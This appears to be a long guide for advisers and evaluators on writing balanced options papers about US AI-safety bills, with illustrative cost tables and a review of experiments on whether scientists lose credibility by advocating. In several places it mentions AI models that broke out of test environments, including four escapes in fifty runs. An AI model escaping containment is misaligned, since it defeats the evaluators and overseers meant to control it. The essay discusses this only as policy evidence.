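An adviser who has already seen how the bills score can always find a criterion that favours the one they prefer. It is safer to ask the member which results she cares about, and agree on a short list with her, before estimating how any bill would perform.

Bardach applies criteria to a policy's outcomes. "Fewer serious accidents" can therefore be a criterion, but "the government sets the standards" cannot, because it describes the bill rather than what the bill might achieve. People who disagree about government standards can still agree that they want fewer serious accidents. Suppose the member chooses two outcomes: the expected loss from a serious accident, and the cost of delays and compliance.

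Bardach treats political acceptability as a separate, practical criterion. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they will still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Of the three proposals, only SAFE has a formal Republican backer. This information belongs in the paper but outside the main score, because a good measure can be unpopular and the member's own support could change its chances.

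### Estimate the effects, with ranges

The figures below are invented to show the method. They assume that, if Congress passes no new law, there is a 10% chance in the next five years of an AI accident that costs $1 trillion, including a money value for deaths. The share of risk that each law removes is an average over the five years, so it accounts for the time before the law takes effect.

| Illustrative figures only | No new federal law | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE |
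|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the accident risk removed | 0% | 20% (5–35%) | 40% (15–60%) | 60% (20–80%) |
| Expected accident loss | $100bn | $80bn | $60bn | $40bn |
| Added cost of delays and compliance | $0 | $5bn ($2–10bn) | $15bn ($5–40bn) | $30bn ($10–80bn) |
| **Total** | **$100bn** | **$85bn** ($67–105bn) | **$75bn** ($45–125bn) | **$70bn** ($30–160bn) |
| Total if the chance of an accident is 2% | $20bn | $21bn | $27bn | $38bn |

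SAFE lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%, so the expected loss is 4% of $1 trillion, or $40 billion. Adding $30 billion for delays and compliance gives $70 billion, the lowest total of the four options. SAFE also has the widest range, so a member who dislikes gambles could reasonably prefer another.

The ranking depends on the assumed 10% chance of an accident without a new law. If the chance is 2%, the order reverses, with no new law first and SAFE last. The Green Book calls the point at which one option overtakes another a switching value. In this example, no new federal law is best below 2.5%, FRONTIER from 2.5% to 5%, MONITOR from 5% to 7.5%, and SAFE above that. The member therefore only needs to judge which of these ranges the probability falls in. The order would also reverse if the chance stayed at 10% but the accident cost $200 billion, because the ranking depends only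 on the probability multiplied by the cost.

SAFE's 60% reduction in risk also depends on the government hiring enough evaluators, an assumption that could be nearly as important. Commenting on a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that a check before release is binding only to the extent that the government's testing centre has the capacity to carry it out. It added that, with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing. Congress controls the centre's budget, unlike the chance of an accident. If the centre kept its present $10 million a year and SAFE therefore removed only 30% of the risk at the same cost, SAFE's total would rise to $100 billion, the same as with no new law and higher than both rivals' totals.

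The UK Treasury has long had officials adjust their estimates for "optimism bias", because people who propose projects tend to understate costs and overstate benefits. An adviser who wants Congress to act should suspect the same bias in their own figures for SAFE.

The probability also has to refer to the same event as the loss. In July's FRONTIER summary, a "catastrophic risk" meant at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A $1 billion loss is a thousandth of the loss in the table and presumably far more likely, so a probability for one would be badly wrong for the other. The table also leaves out human extinction and a permanent loss of control, because no dollar figure for them would mean much. The paper should discuss both in words beside the table, particularly if they are why the adviser is worried.

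### Separate the factual disputes from the disputes about values

The factual disputes include whether independent organisations would catch as many dangers as government evaluators, and how long MONITOR's approvals would take. For each, the adviser can tell the member what evidence exists and what more might arrive before she has to decide. The disputes about values include how much delay to useful products is acceptable for a given cut in risk, and whether federal officials should decide what private companies may release.

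Some provisions mix the two. July's version of FRONTIER required the independent organisations to judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweighed it. An assessor would have to weigh deaths against benefits, just as someone setting a release threshold would. A member who thinks elected politicians should make that judgement has a reason to object to the clause, even if the assessors are excellent scientists. She should check whether the revised text still includes it.

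### Have an opponent review it

The adviser should send the draft to someone who would dislike its likely conclusion. For this paper, that could be an economist who thinks all three proposals would do more harm than good. Showing each option's description to someone who supports that option also helps. The most useful questions for a reviewer are specific: which option is missing, which sentence a supporter would reject, and which number looks wrong.

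The adviser doesn't have to accept every change. If the economist thinks SAFE would cost $100 billion and the adviser thinks $30 billion, the adviser can give both figures with the reasons for each. Averaging the two would produce a number that neither of them believes. A reviewer can also try to guess which option the adviser prefers, though that test works poorly in an office where everybody already knows.

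### Signs of a slanted paper

Henry Kissinger joked that officials liked to offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender. People seem to be drawn to the middle option. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people split evenly between a basic camera and a better one, but when the researchers added a much more expensive model, 57% chose the middle one. Choosing a law isn't much like choosing a camera, but an adviser could try the same tactic by placing SAFE between "do nothing" and a ban on superintelligence.

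The ban is a real proposal. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill that would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet department to police the industry. Including the ban is therefore fair if the paper explains why supporters want it and estimates its effects as carefully as SAFE's. Treasury guidance has officials compare their preferred way forward with a more ambitious and a less ambitious version. Readers should be suspicious if a paper dismisses the options at either end in a sentence each but spends two pages on the middle one.

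Missing options are harder to spot, and an omission proves little by itself because every list is a selection. The member's list leaves out a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating and a narrower bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The adviser should mention both and say that the member asked about the other three. If a paper doesn't say what its author left out, a reader can ask for the longer list and the reason for each cut.

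An adviser would also slant the entry on Anthropic's draft bill by relying only on the company's description or only on a critic's. A company spokesperson said the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and says it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. To describe the draft fairly, the adviser should read it and say which clauses Hashim and the company disagree about.

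Criteria can also decide the result in advance. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The letter openly presents these as minimum demands, which is normal advocacy. If an adviser copied them into an options paper as neutral criteria, the revised FRONTIER Act would fail the first one before anybody had estimated whether it would prevent accidents. An opponent of regulation could also bias the result by scoring the bills on speed of release, cost to developers and freedom to innovate, which is nearly the same as counting one criterion three times. A reader can test whether the criteria are fair by asking whether supporters of the losing option would accept them.

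The last sign is one-sided doubt. In such a paper, experts "warn" of accidents while companies "claim" that delays would be expensive, or the costs have wide ranges and the benefits have none. A reader can test for this by swapping the two sides in a sentence and seeing whether it still sounds reasonable.

### One paragraph, slanted and repaired

The adviser's first draft contains this paragraph:

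> Congress could do nothing and trust companies whose models have already broken out of test environments. It could ban superintelligence altogether. Or it could take the sensible middle course and pass the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill available, which would put government evaluators inside the companies. Industry claims that this would slow innovation, but there is no proof of that, and the danger is real.

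Only the first sentence is clearly false, since passing no new law isn't the same as trusting the companies. The rest misleads by omitting two of the member's four options and the 18-month wait, and by requiring proof of SAFE's costs but not of its benefits. Hashim and colleagues also call SAFE the strongest of the three. That is reasonable in a newsletter that openly welcomes tough bills, but in an options paper "strongest" implies that strictness is a merit before the member has decided whether it is.

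A repaired version might read:

Without a new federal law, three states would keep their own rules, and the White House could continue asking companies to delay releases. FRONTIER would add checks by independent organisations but no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would also require approval before release. SAFE would use government evaluators and binding standards, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Models have already broken out of test environments, which is evidence of danger but doesn't show which law would reduce it most. We are unsure how many accidents each proposal would prevent or how long it would delay harmless models.

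The repaired paragraph is longer and duller. It still mentions the escapes, because removing an alarming fact would slant the paper the other way.

### Whether to state a preference

Bardach advises analysts to decide what they would do even when someone else will make the decision. If the adviser still can't choose after filling in the table, the trade-offs probably aren't clear enough for the member either. This is a good reason to form a preference, but whether to write it down is a separate question.

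The best argument for stating the adviser's preference is that it may have affected the paper anyway. The adviser guessed at 60% for SAFE and 20% for FRONTIER, and a member who knows that the adviser wants SAFE will be more sceptical of those figures. The member is also likely to ask which option the adviser prefers, and British ministers usually get a recommendation without asking.

On the other hand, a recommendation lets a busy reader skip comparing the options. It also depends on judgements about acceptable risk that voters elected the member to make. If she passes the paper on, colleagues who have never met the adviser may treat the adviser's preference as a technical finding.

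A conditional recommendation avoids most of these problems. Using the invented figures, the adviser could write: "If you think the chance of a trillion-dollar accident is above 7.5%, and you expect Congress to pay for enough evaluators, SAFE is the best option. If you think it is below 2.5%, you would do better with no new federal law." The member gets definite advice but supplies the probability herself.

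For an undecided member, the adviser should probably put their own preference on a separate last page, which she can remove before sharing the paper. That page should give the reason for the preference and what would change the adviser's mind, for example: "I would support SAFE because I think an accident is more likely than most researchers do, but I'd switch to MONITOR if Congress didn't fund the testing centre." If she has asked for a recommendation from the start, the preference can go first, so she at least knows which way the adviser leans. A paper for a whole committee should usually leave the preference out, and members who want to know it can ask.

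## What advocacy costs in credibility

An adviser who writes "I would support SAFE" on the last page of an options paper may worry that the member will trust the earlier pages less. Many scientists share this worry, which keeps some of them out of policy altogether. Over the past decade, researchers have tested it by showing people a scientist who argues for something and asking how credible the scientist seems, meaning how competent, honest and well-intentioned. Arguing for a policy usually reduced credibility little or not at all. Arguing for an intrusive mandate reduced it more, and siding with a political party reduced it the most. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American public's reactions to scientists in other fields, so it may not predict how a minister would react to an adviser on AI.

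### Arguing for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. More than 1,200 Americans read a Facebook post about climate change by a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The post had six versions, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016), ranging from a report that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a particular measure, such as limiting carbon dioxide from coal power plants. Readers found Wilson about equally credible in every version except the one where he called for more nuclear power plants, which made him slightly less credible. Trust in the wider scientific community hardly changed.

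Limiting coal plants and building new nuclear plants are equally specific proposals, so Kotcher's team suspected that readers objected to the policy rather than the advocacy. Some of the same researchers then tested other topics in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They gave 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson, this time presented as an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only about the danger, while others also read his call for a new law, which was either mild or more contested. Everyone then rated him on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society.

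The table shows how much each proposal changed his average rating on an eight-point scale, compared with only describing the danger. Chance would rarely produce differences as large as those in bold.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (signs about hand-washing) | **−0.38** (compulsory yearly flu shots) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (warning labels) | +0.17 (limits on medicinal use) |
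| Severe weather | **+0.28** (weather alerts) | **+0.26** (limits on coastal building) |
| Climate change | **+0.29** (tax rebates for solar panels) | +0.01 (stricter regulation) |

Ratings varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.42 points. The flu-shot mandate therefore lowered Wilson's credibility by about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a scientist from the middle of the range to roughly the 39th percentile. This modest loss is the only clear one in the table. Three of the proposals clearly raised his credibility, perhaps because people who have just read about a danger want to know what to do about it.

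The results near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because only about 200 people read each version and chance alone could move a result by nearly 0.3 points in either direction. The drop in Wilson's credibility from advocating stricter climate regulation may have been anywhere from zero to most of the drop from advocating flu shots.

Controversy doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Readers rated the flu-shot mandate the most controversial of the four contested proposals, at 3.64 out of 5, but the climate proposal was close behind at 3.51. Beall and colleagues suggest the difference may be that compulsory vaccination affects everybody's body, while few people own land on the coast. If they are right, advocating a law that made AI companies test their models would probably do little harm to an expert's credibility with the public, since the law would bind only a few firms. Advocating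 a law that stopped people from running powerful models on their own computers might be more like advocating the flu-shot mandate.

Surveys also suggest that people like advocacy more in principle than in particular cases. *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of about 900 people in the two countries. *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, gives the figures. Among Americans, 74% thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies, but only 62% thought so when the policy was a carbon tax. Among Germans, support fell from 70% to 51%. Climate scientists were asked similar questions and were more reluctant than the public. Only 59% of the American ones thought they should advocate specific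 policies.

The general willingness extends beyond climate and those two countries. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found that most people surveyed in most countries wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. But an AI expert who relied on that finding when proposing a licensing law would probably be disappointed, for the same reason as the climate scientist proposing a carbon tax.

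### What people think the adviser wants

Beall and colleagues also asked readers why they thought Wilson had written his article. People who read his call for compulsory flu shots were less inclined to believe he wanted to serve the public, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Among everyone who read about flu, each extra point of belief in that motive went with 0.41 points more credibility, when the other motives were held equal. Multiplying the two gives the part of the loss that runs through this belief:

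−0.37 × 0.41 ≈ −0.15.

That is about two-fifths of the 0.38 points Wilson lost. The researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs, so the causation could partly run the other way. People who already distrusted Wilson may have decided that he had bad motives.

Readers also noticed that Wilson was trying to persuade them, but this did not hurt his credibility. On flu and climate change, those who saw a stronger wish to persuade found him slightly more credible. Suspecting him of political motives made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other motives. An adviser can apparently argue openly without losing credibility, provided that people think the argument is for their benefit.

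The effect of advocacy on credibility also depends on what the audience expects. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some people to expect climate scientists to persuade and others to expect them to inform. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. On that evidence, British civil servants may lose no credibility by recommending an option in a submission, because ministers expect a recommendation. An evaluator who asks for a new law after a minister has invited them to explain a test result is more likely to lose credibility.

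People tend to doubt scientists' motives more than their ability. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 Americans into five groups, from enthusiasts to people estranged from science, and every group rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. Competence still matters a great deal. In *‘Follow the science’*, an experiment with British and American participants, describing a scientist's work as high rather than low quality raised trust by 27 percentage points, while describing the scientist as in touch with ordinary people's lives raised it by 14. An evaluator who is good at testing models therefore starts with a considerable advantage, and is more likely to lose a minister's trust by seeming to have an agenda than by seeming to know too little.

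### Taking a side in party politics

Scientists lose much more credibility when readers can see which party they support. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles contained political posts based on real tweets. Respondents found a strongly Republican academic 39% less credible than a politically neutral one, and a strongly Democratic academic 11% less credible. The drops for moderate Republican and moderate Democratic academics were 9% and 7%. Respondents were also 42% less willing to read the strong Republican's opinions and 10.7% less willing to read the strong Democrat's. The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000.

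Confidence in Republican academics depended on the respondent's own party, so the results don't show that Americans in general distrust them. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and Republican academics lower. Republican respondents preferred moderately Republican academics but, like Democrats, had less confidence in the most conservative ones.

Alabrese and colleagues found the same among 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to put their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic academics were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. They were probably this small because many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists were about as biased against Democrats as liberal ones were against Republicans.

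Institutions can lose credibility too. In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half of them read about the endorsement, and the other half about the journal's new page design. News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' confidence in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, about three times Dr Wilson's loss over the flu-shot mandate, and their confidence that the journal was unbiased by 0.63. It raised Biden supporters' confidence in the journal's knowledge by only 0.11.

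The loss of trust also changed what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new, fast-spreading variants of the coronavirus. About 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about page design asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by around 0.15 standard deviations. The endorsement drove away readers who could have used the journal's information. It changed hardly anyone's mind about Biden or Trump, and Zhang could measure no gain for Biden. He adds that his experiment shows what learning about an endorsement can do, but that he doesn't know how long the effect lasts.

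American law fits these findings rather badly. It lets most federal employees campaign for a candidate at weekends, which could seriously harm an evaluator's reputation if the other party noticed, but it restricts lobbying for a measure at work, which seems to do less harm. British rules fit the findings better because they keep senior civil servants out of political controversy altogether.

### Why the results seem to conflict

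Kotcher's experiment tested a meteorologist asking for a policy measure, while Zhang's tested Nature telling people how to vote. A campaigner who cited the first to show that advocacy is harmless, or an opponent who cited the second to show that it is ruinous, would be generalising from one kind of advocacy. Zhang draws this distinction using Donner's continuum from science to advocacy, which places telling people how to vote much further towards advocacy than supporting a policy.

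Readers also infer more from a scientist's support for a party than from support for a policy. Alabrese and colleagues draw on an economic theory in which people who can't check a source judge it by how well it agrees with what they already believe. If a meteorologist wants limits on coal plants, a reader learns one opinion, which the meteorologist might well have reached by studying the weather. Support for a party suggests a whole set of opinions, most of them unrelated to meteorology, and a reader who opposes that party may start to wonder what else the scientist has distorted to fit them.

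Zhang found some support for this explanation. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. The first group learned something new about the journal, whereas the second had already taken the endorsement into account. An institute with a reputation for neutrality may therefore lose the most trust from a single partisan act, and AI forecasts are about as hard for a reader to check as any claim in science.

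An average can conceal a loss of credibility if a proposal raises a scientist's standing with one party and lowers it equally with the other. Beall and colleagues checked for this and found that political ideology explained little of their results. Such opposing reactions are more likely on subjects where the parties have already taken sides.

Research can't always be separated from politics. In another experiment, Alabrese and colleagues presented fictional economists who posted only about research on politically charged subjects. When that research suited Democratic views, Democrats found these economists more credible than economists who posted about other research, and Republicans found them less credible. An evaluator who publishes a paper on AI escaping human control could gain or lose trust in the same way without recommending anything.

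### Protest and open fear

Activism seems to reduce a scientist's credibility a little more than arguing for a policy does, though the experiments disagree. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists. One went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and interviews. Readers thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but just as persuasive.

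A second experiment, with 636 people, compared an activist scientist recently arrested for trying to block trains with a scientist who stuck to teaching and research. Participants again saw the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less. Thürmer and colleagues call these effects "small but reliable".

The profiles in the first experiment also differed in how the scientists described their roles. The activist said there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world", while the other scientist claimed to speak as a neutral expert. Some of the lost credibility could therefore come from mixing the roles rather than from the rallies, which would fit Pielke's complaint about officials who leave it unclear whom they speak for. An activist who had promised to keep the roles separate might have lost less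 credibility, but nobody tested that.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that 2,856 Americans rated an environmental scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling as no less credible than one who only endorsed it, even when the protest ended in arrests. As Thürmer and colleagues point out, no version included a scientist who did neither, so the experiment can't show whether involvement in the protest lowered the scientist's credibility. The scientist's involvement also didn't measurably help the cause, since people who read about it supported drilling about as much as those who read about a protest by ordinary citizens.

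Many evaluators who would never join a march still wonder whether to admit that they are frightened. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) had 882 Americans read a blog post by a fictional climate scientist who was hopeful about the planet's future, "extremely scared" about it, or silent on his feelings. Neither hope nor fear significantly lowered his credibility. This is some comfort to an evaluator who tells a minister, "I took this job partly because I was worried." But most of the readers had heard about climate change for decades, and a minister might react differently to fear of an event that has never happened.

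### How the public sees AI scientists

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to an AI expert who argues for a law. The nearest evidence is a survey of how Americans see AI scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings from a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Panel members rated scientists on thirteen statements, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

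In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, while scientists in general scored 3.91 and 3.56. The gap between the two scores was about twice as wide for AI scientists. Their lowest score, 2.33, was for whether their work avoids unintended consequences.

In the same survey, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did on the combined scale, and in 2023 the gap for climate scientists was 1.32. For AI scientists in 2025 it was only 0.28. If party loyalty drives the largest losses of credibility, an AI expert who argues for a policy risks less credibility than a climate scientist does, at least as long as the parties don't divide over AI.

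AI policy may not stay bipartisan for very long. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether it will remain so. Campaign groups for and against AI regulation have since spent money on elections, and the Annenberg figures are nearly two years old. Experts could also help create a partisan divide. A survey taken just before and after American scientists held the March for Science in 2017 found that liberals came to think better of scientists and conservatives came to think worse of them. A group of prominent AI safety researchers who endorsed one party's candidates might have a similar effect.

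It is also unclear whom the respondents had in mind. Most presumably took "AI scientist" to mean someone who builds AI, and the low score for unintended consequences suggests the same. People might trust an evaluator who tests models for danger more than they trust the builders, because the evaluator shares their worry. Or they might not see the difference, particularly if the evaluator used to work for an AI company.

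### When the audience is in government

Officials and legislators are harder to study than the public, and there are far fewer of them. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe a rare experiment on AI with legislators as its subjects. In late 2021, they and a non-partisan think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, signed up for a webinar or attended one.

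The resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the plain description. The difference between the two was too small to matter. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition with legislators in both parties. Legislators in states that hadn't passed any AI laws were the most likely to respond.

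The experiment measured attention, not trust, and people often click on things they don't believe. But it does suggest why an evaluator might be tempted to describe only the most alarming of the four escapes. A vivid account of that escape will probably hold a minister's attention at least as well as an explanation that there were four in fifty runs. Both accounts are true, but only the second gives the minister a fair idea of the risk.

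*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists' expertise had no detectable effect on legislators. An adviser who risks some credibility to win a vote may therefore fail to win it.

For a study published in 2012, Abby Haynes and colleagues asked Australian ministers, ministerial advisers and civil servants how they chose public health researchers to consult. The policymakers wanted competence, which included a strong academic reputation, pragmatism and some understanding of how government works. They also wanted integrity, meaning independence and faithful reporting of research, and what Haynes and colleagues call benevolence, meaning commitment to the reform that the government was pursuing.

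The last of these complicates the case for neutrality, because a completely detached expert would fall short on it. A minister who has decided to regulate AI may well prefer an adviser who wants the regulation to succeed, but a successor elected on a promise to repeal it would presumably want someone else. An adviser who is trusted by one government for being committed to a cause may therefore lose that trust under the next. This matters most to career officials, who have to serve both. The policymakers in these interviews were also describing what they valued, and people don't always know what has persuaded them.

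Bruce Smith's two congressional staff directors had dealt for years with the lobbyists they relied on for scientific advice, whereas a participant in an experiment encounters Dr Wilson only once, in about a minute of reading.

### Telling people where you stand

The law already requires some officials to disclose their finances, and an adviser can voluntarily disclose much more. Disclosure may help if interests are less harmful when the listener knows about them, but it can also make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 with an experiment using jars of coins.

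Participants guessed how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate. Others earned more when the guesses were high, and participants learned this in half of those cases.

The advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about this interest discounted the advice, but not by enough. They were less accurate than the guessers who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

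Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosing a bias can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser who has admitted to a bias may also feel free to indulge it, since the listener has had fair warning.

Safety-motivated evaluators aren't paid more when a minister delays a model, so the comparison with the coins is loose. But disclosing a belief could have the same effect. An evaluator who has told the minister "I'm more worried than most people" may feel less need to justify an estimate of 10% when the evidence supports 4%. A simple precaution is to settle the estimates and have a sceptical colleague check them before disclosing anything. An adviser who writes the options paper first and adds a personal preference on the last page already does more or less this.

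In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser revealed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down could look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Ministers therefore shouldn't have to respond to a recommendation while the evaluator who made it is still in the room.

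Later, more encouraging work found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they knew they would have to disclose it. This effect helps with shares, which an official can sell, but not with a belief that AI is likely to end in disaster.

A 2017 study by Kevin Elliott and colleagues came closer to the safety-motivated expert's situation. It presented readers with a fictional scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, and who in some versions acknowledged holding certain values. Acknowledging values seemed to lower the scientist's credibility, though the effect depended on whether readers shared the values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. People also tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. An evaluator known to fear AI should therefore be unusually believable when reporting that a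 model looks harmless, and a minister who has heard a few such reports has a reason to listen when the evaluator later raises an alarm.

An adviser who says nothing about an allegiance has to hope the minister doesn't find out. None of these experiments measured what happens when an audience discovers a hidden allegiance, but Zhang's result on unexpected endorsements suggests that the surprise would increase the loss of credibility. Politicians who already suspect a connection to effective altruism are likely to look for one.

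### From the experiments to a minister's office

Most of these experiments used a fictional scientist and a single short text, with nobody arguing the other side. Real advisers face opponents who want to discredit them. A rival can quote an evaluator's newspaper article out of context in Parliament years later, and no experiment includes that. But real advisers can also recover credibility. A minister who has worked with an evaluator for two years has seen which warnings came true, so one recommendation will change the minister's opinion of the evaluator much less than it would change a stranger's.

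The effects are also averages over hundreds of people, whereas an adviser usually has to convince one person, such as a minister. A loss of 0.27 standard deviations could mean that everyone trusts the scientist a little less, or that most people don't care and a few trust the scientist much less. If the minister is one of those few, the average understates the loss. The minister's party and past statements on regulation are probably a better guide to the minister's reaction than the experiments are.

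Experts who advocate may lose credibility with other scientists and with AI companies, as well as with the public and ministers. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that an advocate risks losing credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to judge whether the research is sound. AI evaluators also depend on the companies whose models they test. UK AISI has no legal power to demand models, and a company that sees one of its evaluators campaigning for a ban might stop handing them over. That could leave the evaluator with nothing to test, even if the public still trusted it fully.

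Advocacy can also reduce trust in the advocate's colleagues. Kotcher's team found no effect on trust in the wider scientific community, but Zhang found a small one, as did Thürmer and colleagues for scientists in the activist's field. A large profession can withstand a small loss of trust, but a testing institute has few staff. The same minister will need to believe many of them, including some who may not share the advocate's opinions.

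An institute could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by adding a recommendation to a random half of its briefings, with the agreement of the officials who read them. A week later, it could ask the readers what the evaluators had found, how confident they themselves were in the finding, and how much they trusted the evaluators. Even a few dozen replies would come from the right audience and concern real findings by real evaluators, but detecting an effect as small as the flu-shot effect would take many more.

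## When and how to argue for a measure

Recommending a measure seems to cost an adviser little credibility in most cases, but that doesn't show that safety-motivated experts ought to argue for anything. Those who think they should usually reason along these lines:

- An expert who foresees grave harm has a duty to warn people about it.
- A neutral list of options is a poor warning, because it can make a reckless option look respectable.
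- AI companies argue for what they want, so a neutral expert leaves them unopposed.
- Ministers and legislators often ask, "What would you do?"
- The expert should therefore argue for the measure most likely to prevent the harm.

The premises are all at least partly true, but they support less than the conclusion claims.

### Testing the case for advocacy

Climate scientists have argued about the duty to warn for longer than AI researchers have. In 2018 Lydia Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 climate scientists, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, and published the results in 2025 as *Advocacy*. Many felt that public funding or rare knowledge obliged them to speak. One compared a silent scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient about their cancer. Others accepted the duty but thought it ended with a public talk, and that people should then make up their own minds and vote.

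The comparison with a doctor supports the warning better than it supports any particular measure. A doctor recommends treatment to one patient, who usually wants to live and can refuse, whereas a minister decides for millions of people who disagree about how much delay is acceptable. Four escapes in fifty runs is also more like a shadow on a scan than a diagnosis. The evaluator has to report it, say how serious it could be and suggest another test, but would need more evidence before insisting on a drastic measure.

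Some of the scientists described how a scientist can misread a government's inaction after a warning. The scientist briefs policymakers carefully and recommends nothing, while privately thinking that the research obviously calls for some change in policy. When nothing changes, the scientist assumes the policymakers didn't understand and explains the research again, though they may have understood it and disagreed. An evaluator can check by asking the minister to describe the risk and give the reason for waiting. If the minister can do both, the evaluator has conveyed the warning and needs another justification for any further pressure.

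The complaint about neutral lists is fair when a list doesn't show how large the benefits and harms are. "Release the model and monitor it" looks reasonable if it has three advantages and three drawbacks like every other option. It looks different if the adviser writes that choosing it means accepting a 4% chance of serious harm to avoid a two-month delay. An honest broker can write that sentence, so the remedy is usually a better list. The complaint is stronger when nobody can estimate the harm. Saying nothing isn't always safe either, since some of the climate scientists said that people had taken their silence as support for the other side.

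The companies do argue their case. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) counts at least 530 documented meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In the science department's meetings about AI, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1; that department runs UK AISI. The assessment's two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

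These figures cover outsiders, whereas the evaluator already works for the department. The imbalance is a good reason for somebody to argue against the companies, and campaign groups do. But a minister who has already heard from many lobbyists probably gains more from a reliable account of the test than from another lobbyist.

Politicians do ask advisers what to do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), a ControlAI adviser recalls that one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An honest broker could answer with a list of options, such as asking a parliamentary question, requesting the test results or backing an amendment. If a politician asks "What would you do?", an evaluator who has a preference can give it with the reasons, but neither question is an invitation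 to start a campaign.

The premises therefore justify a clear warning and, if the minister wants one, a recommendation. To justify campaigning, an expert would also have to show that the people in charge haven't heard the warning or are concealing it, and that a public argument from this expert would help.

### The case against

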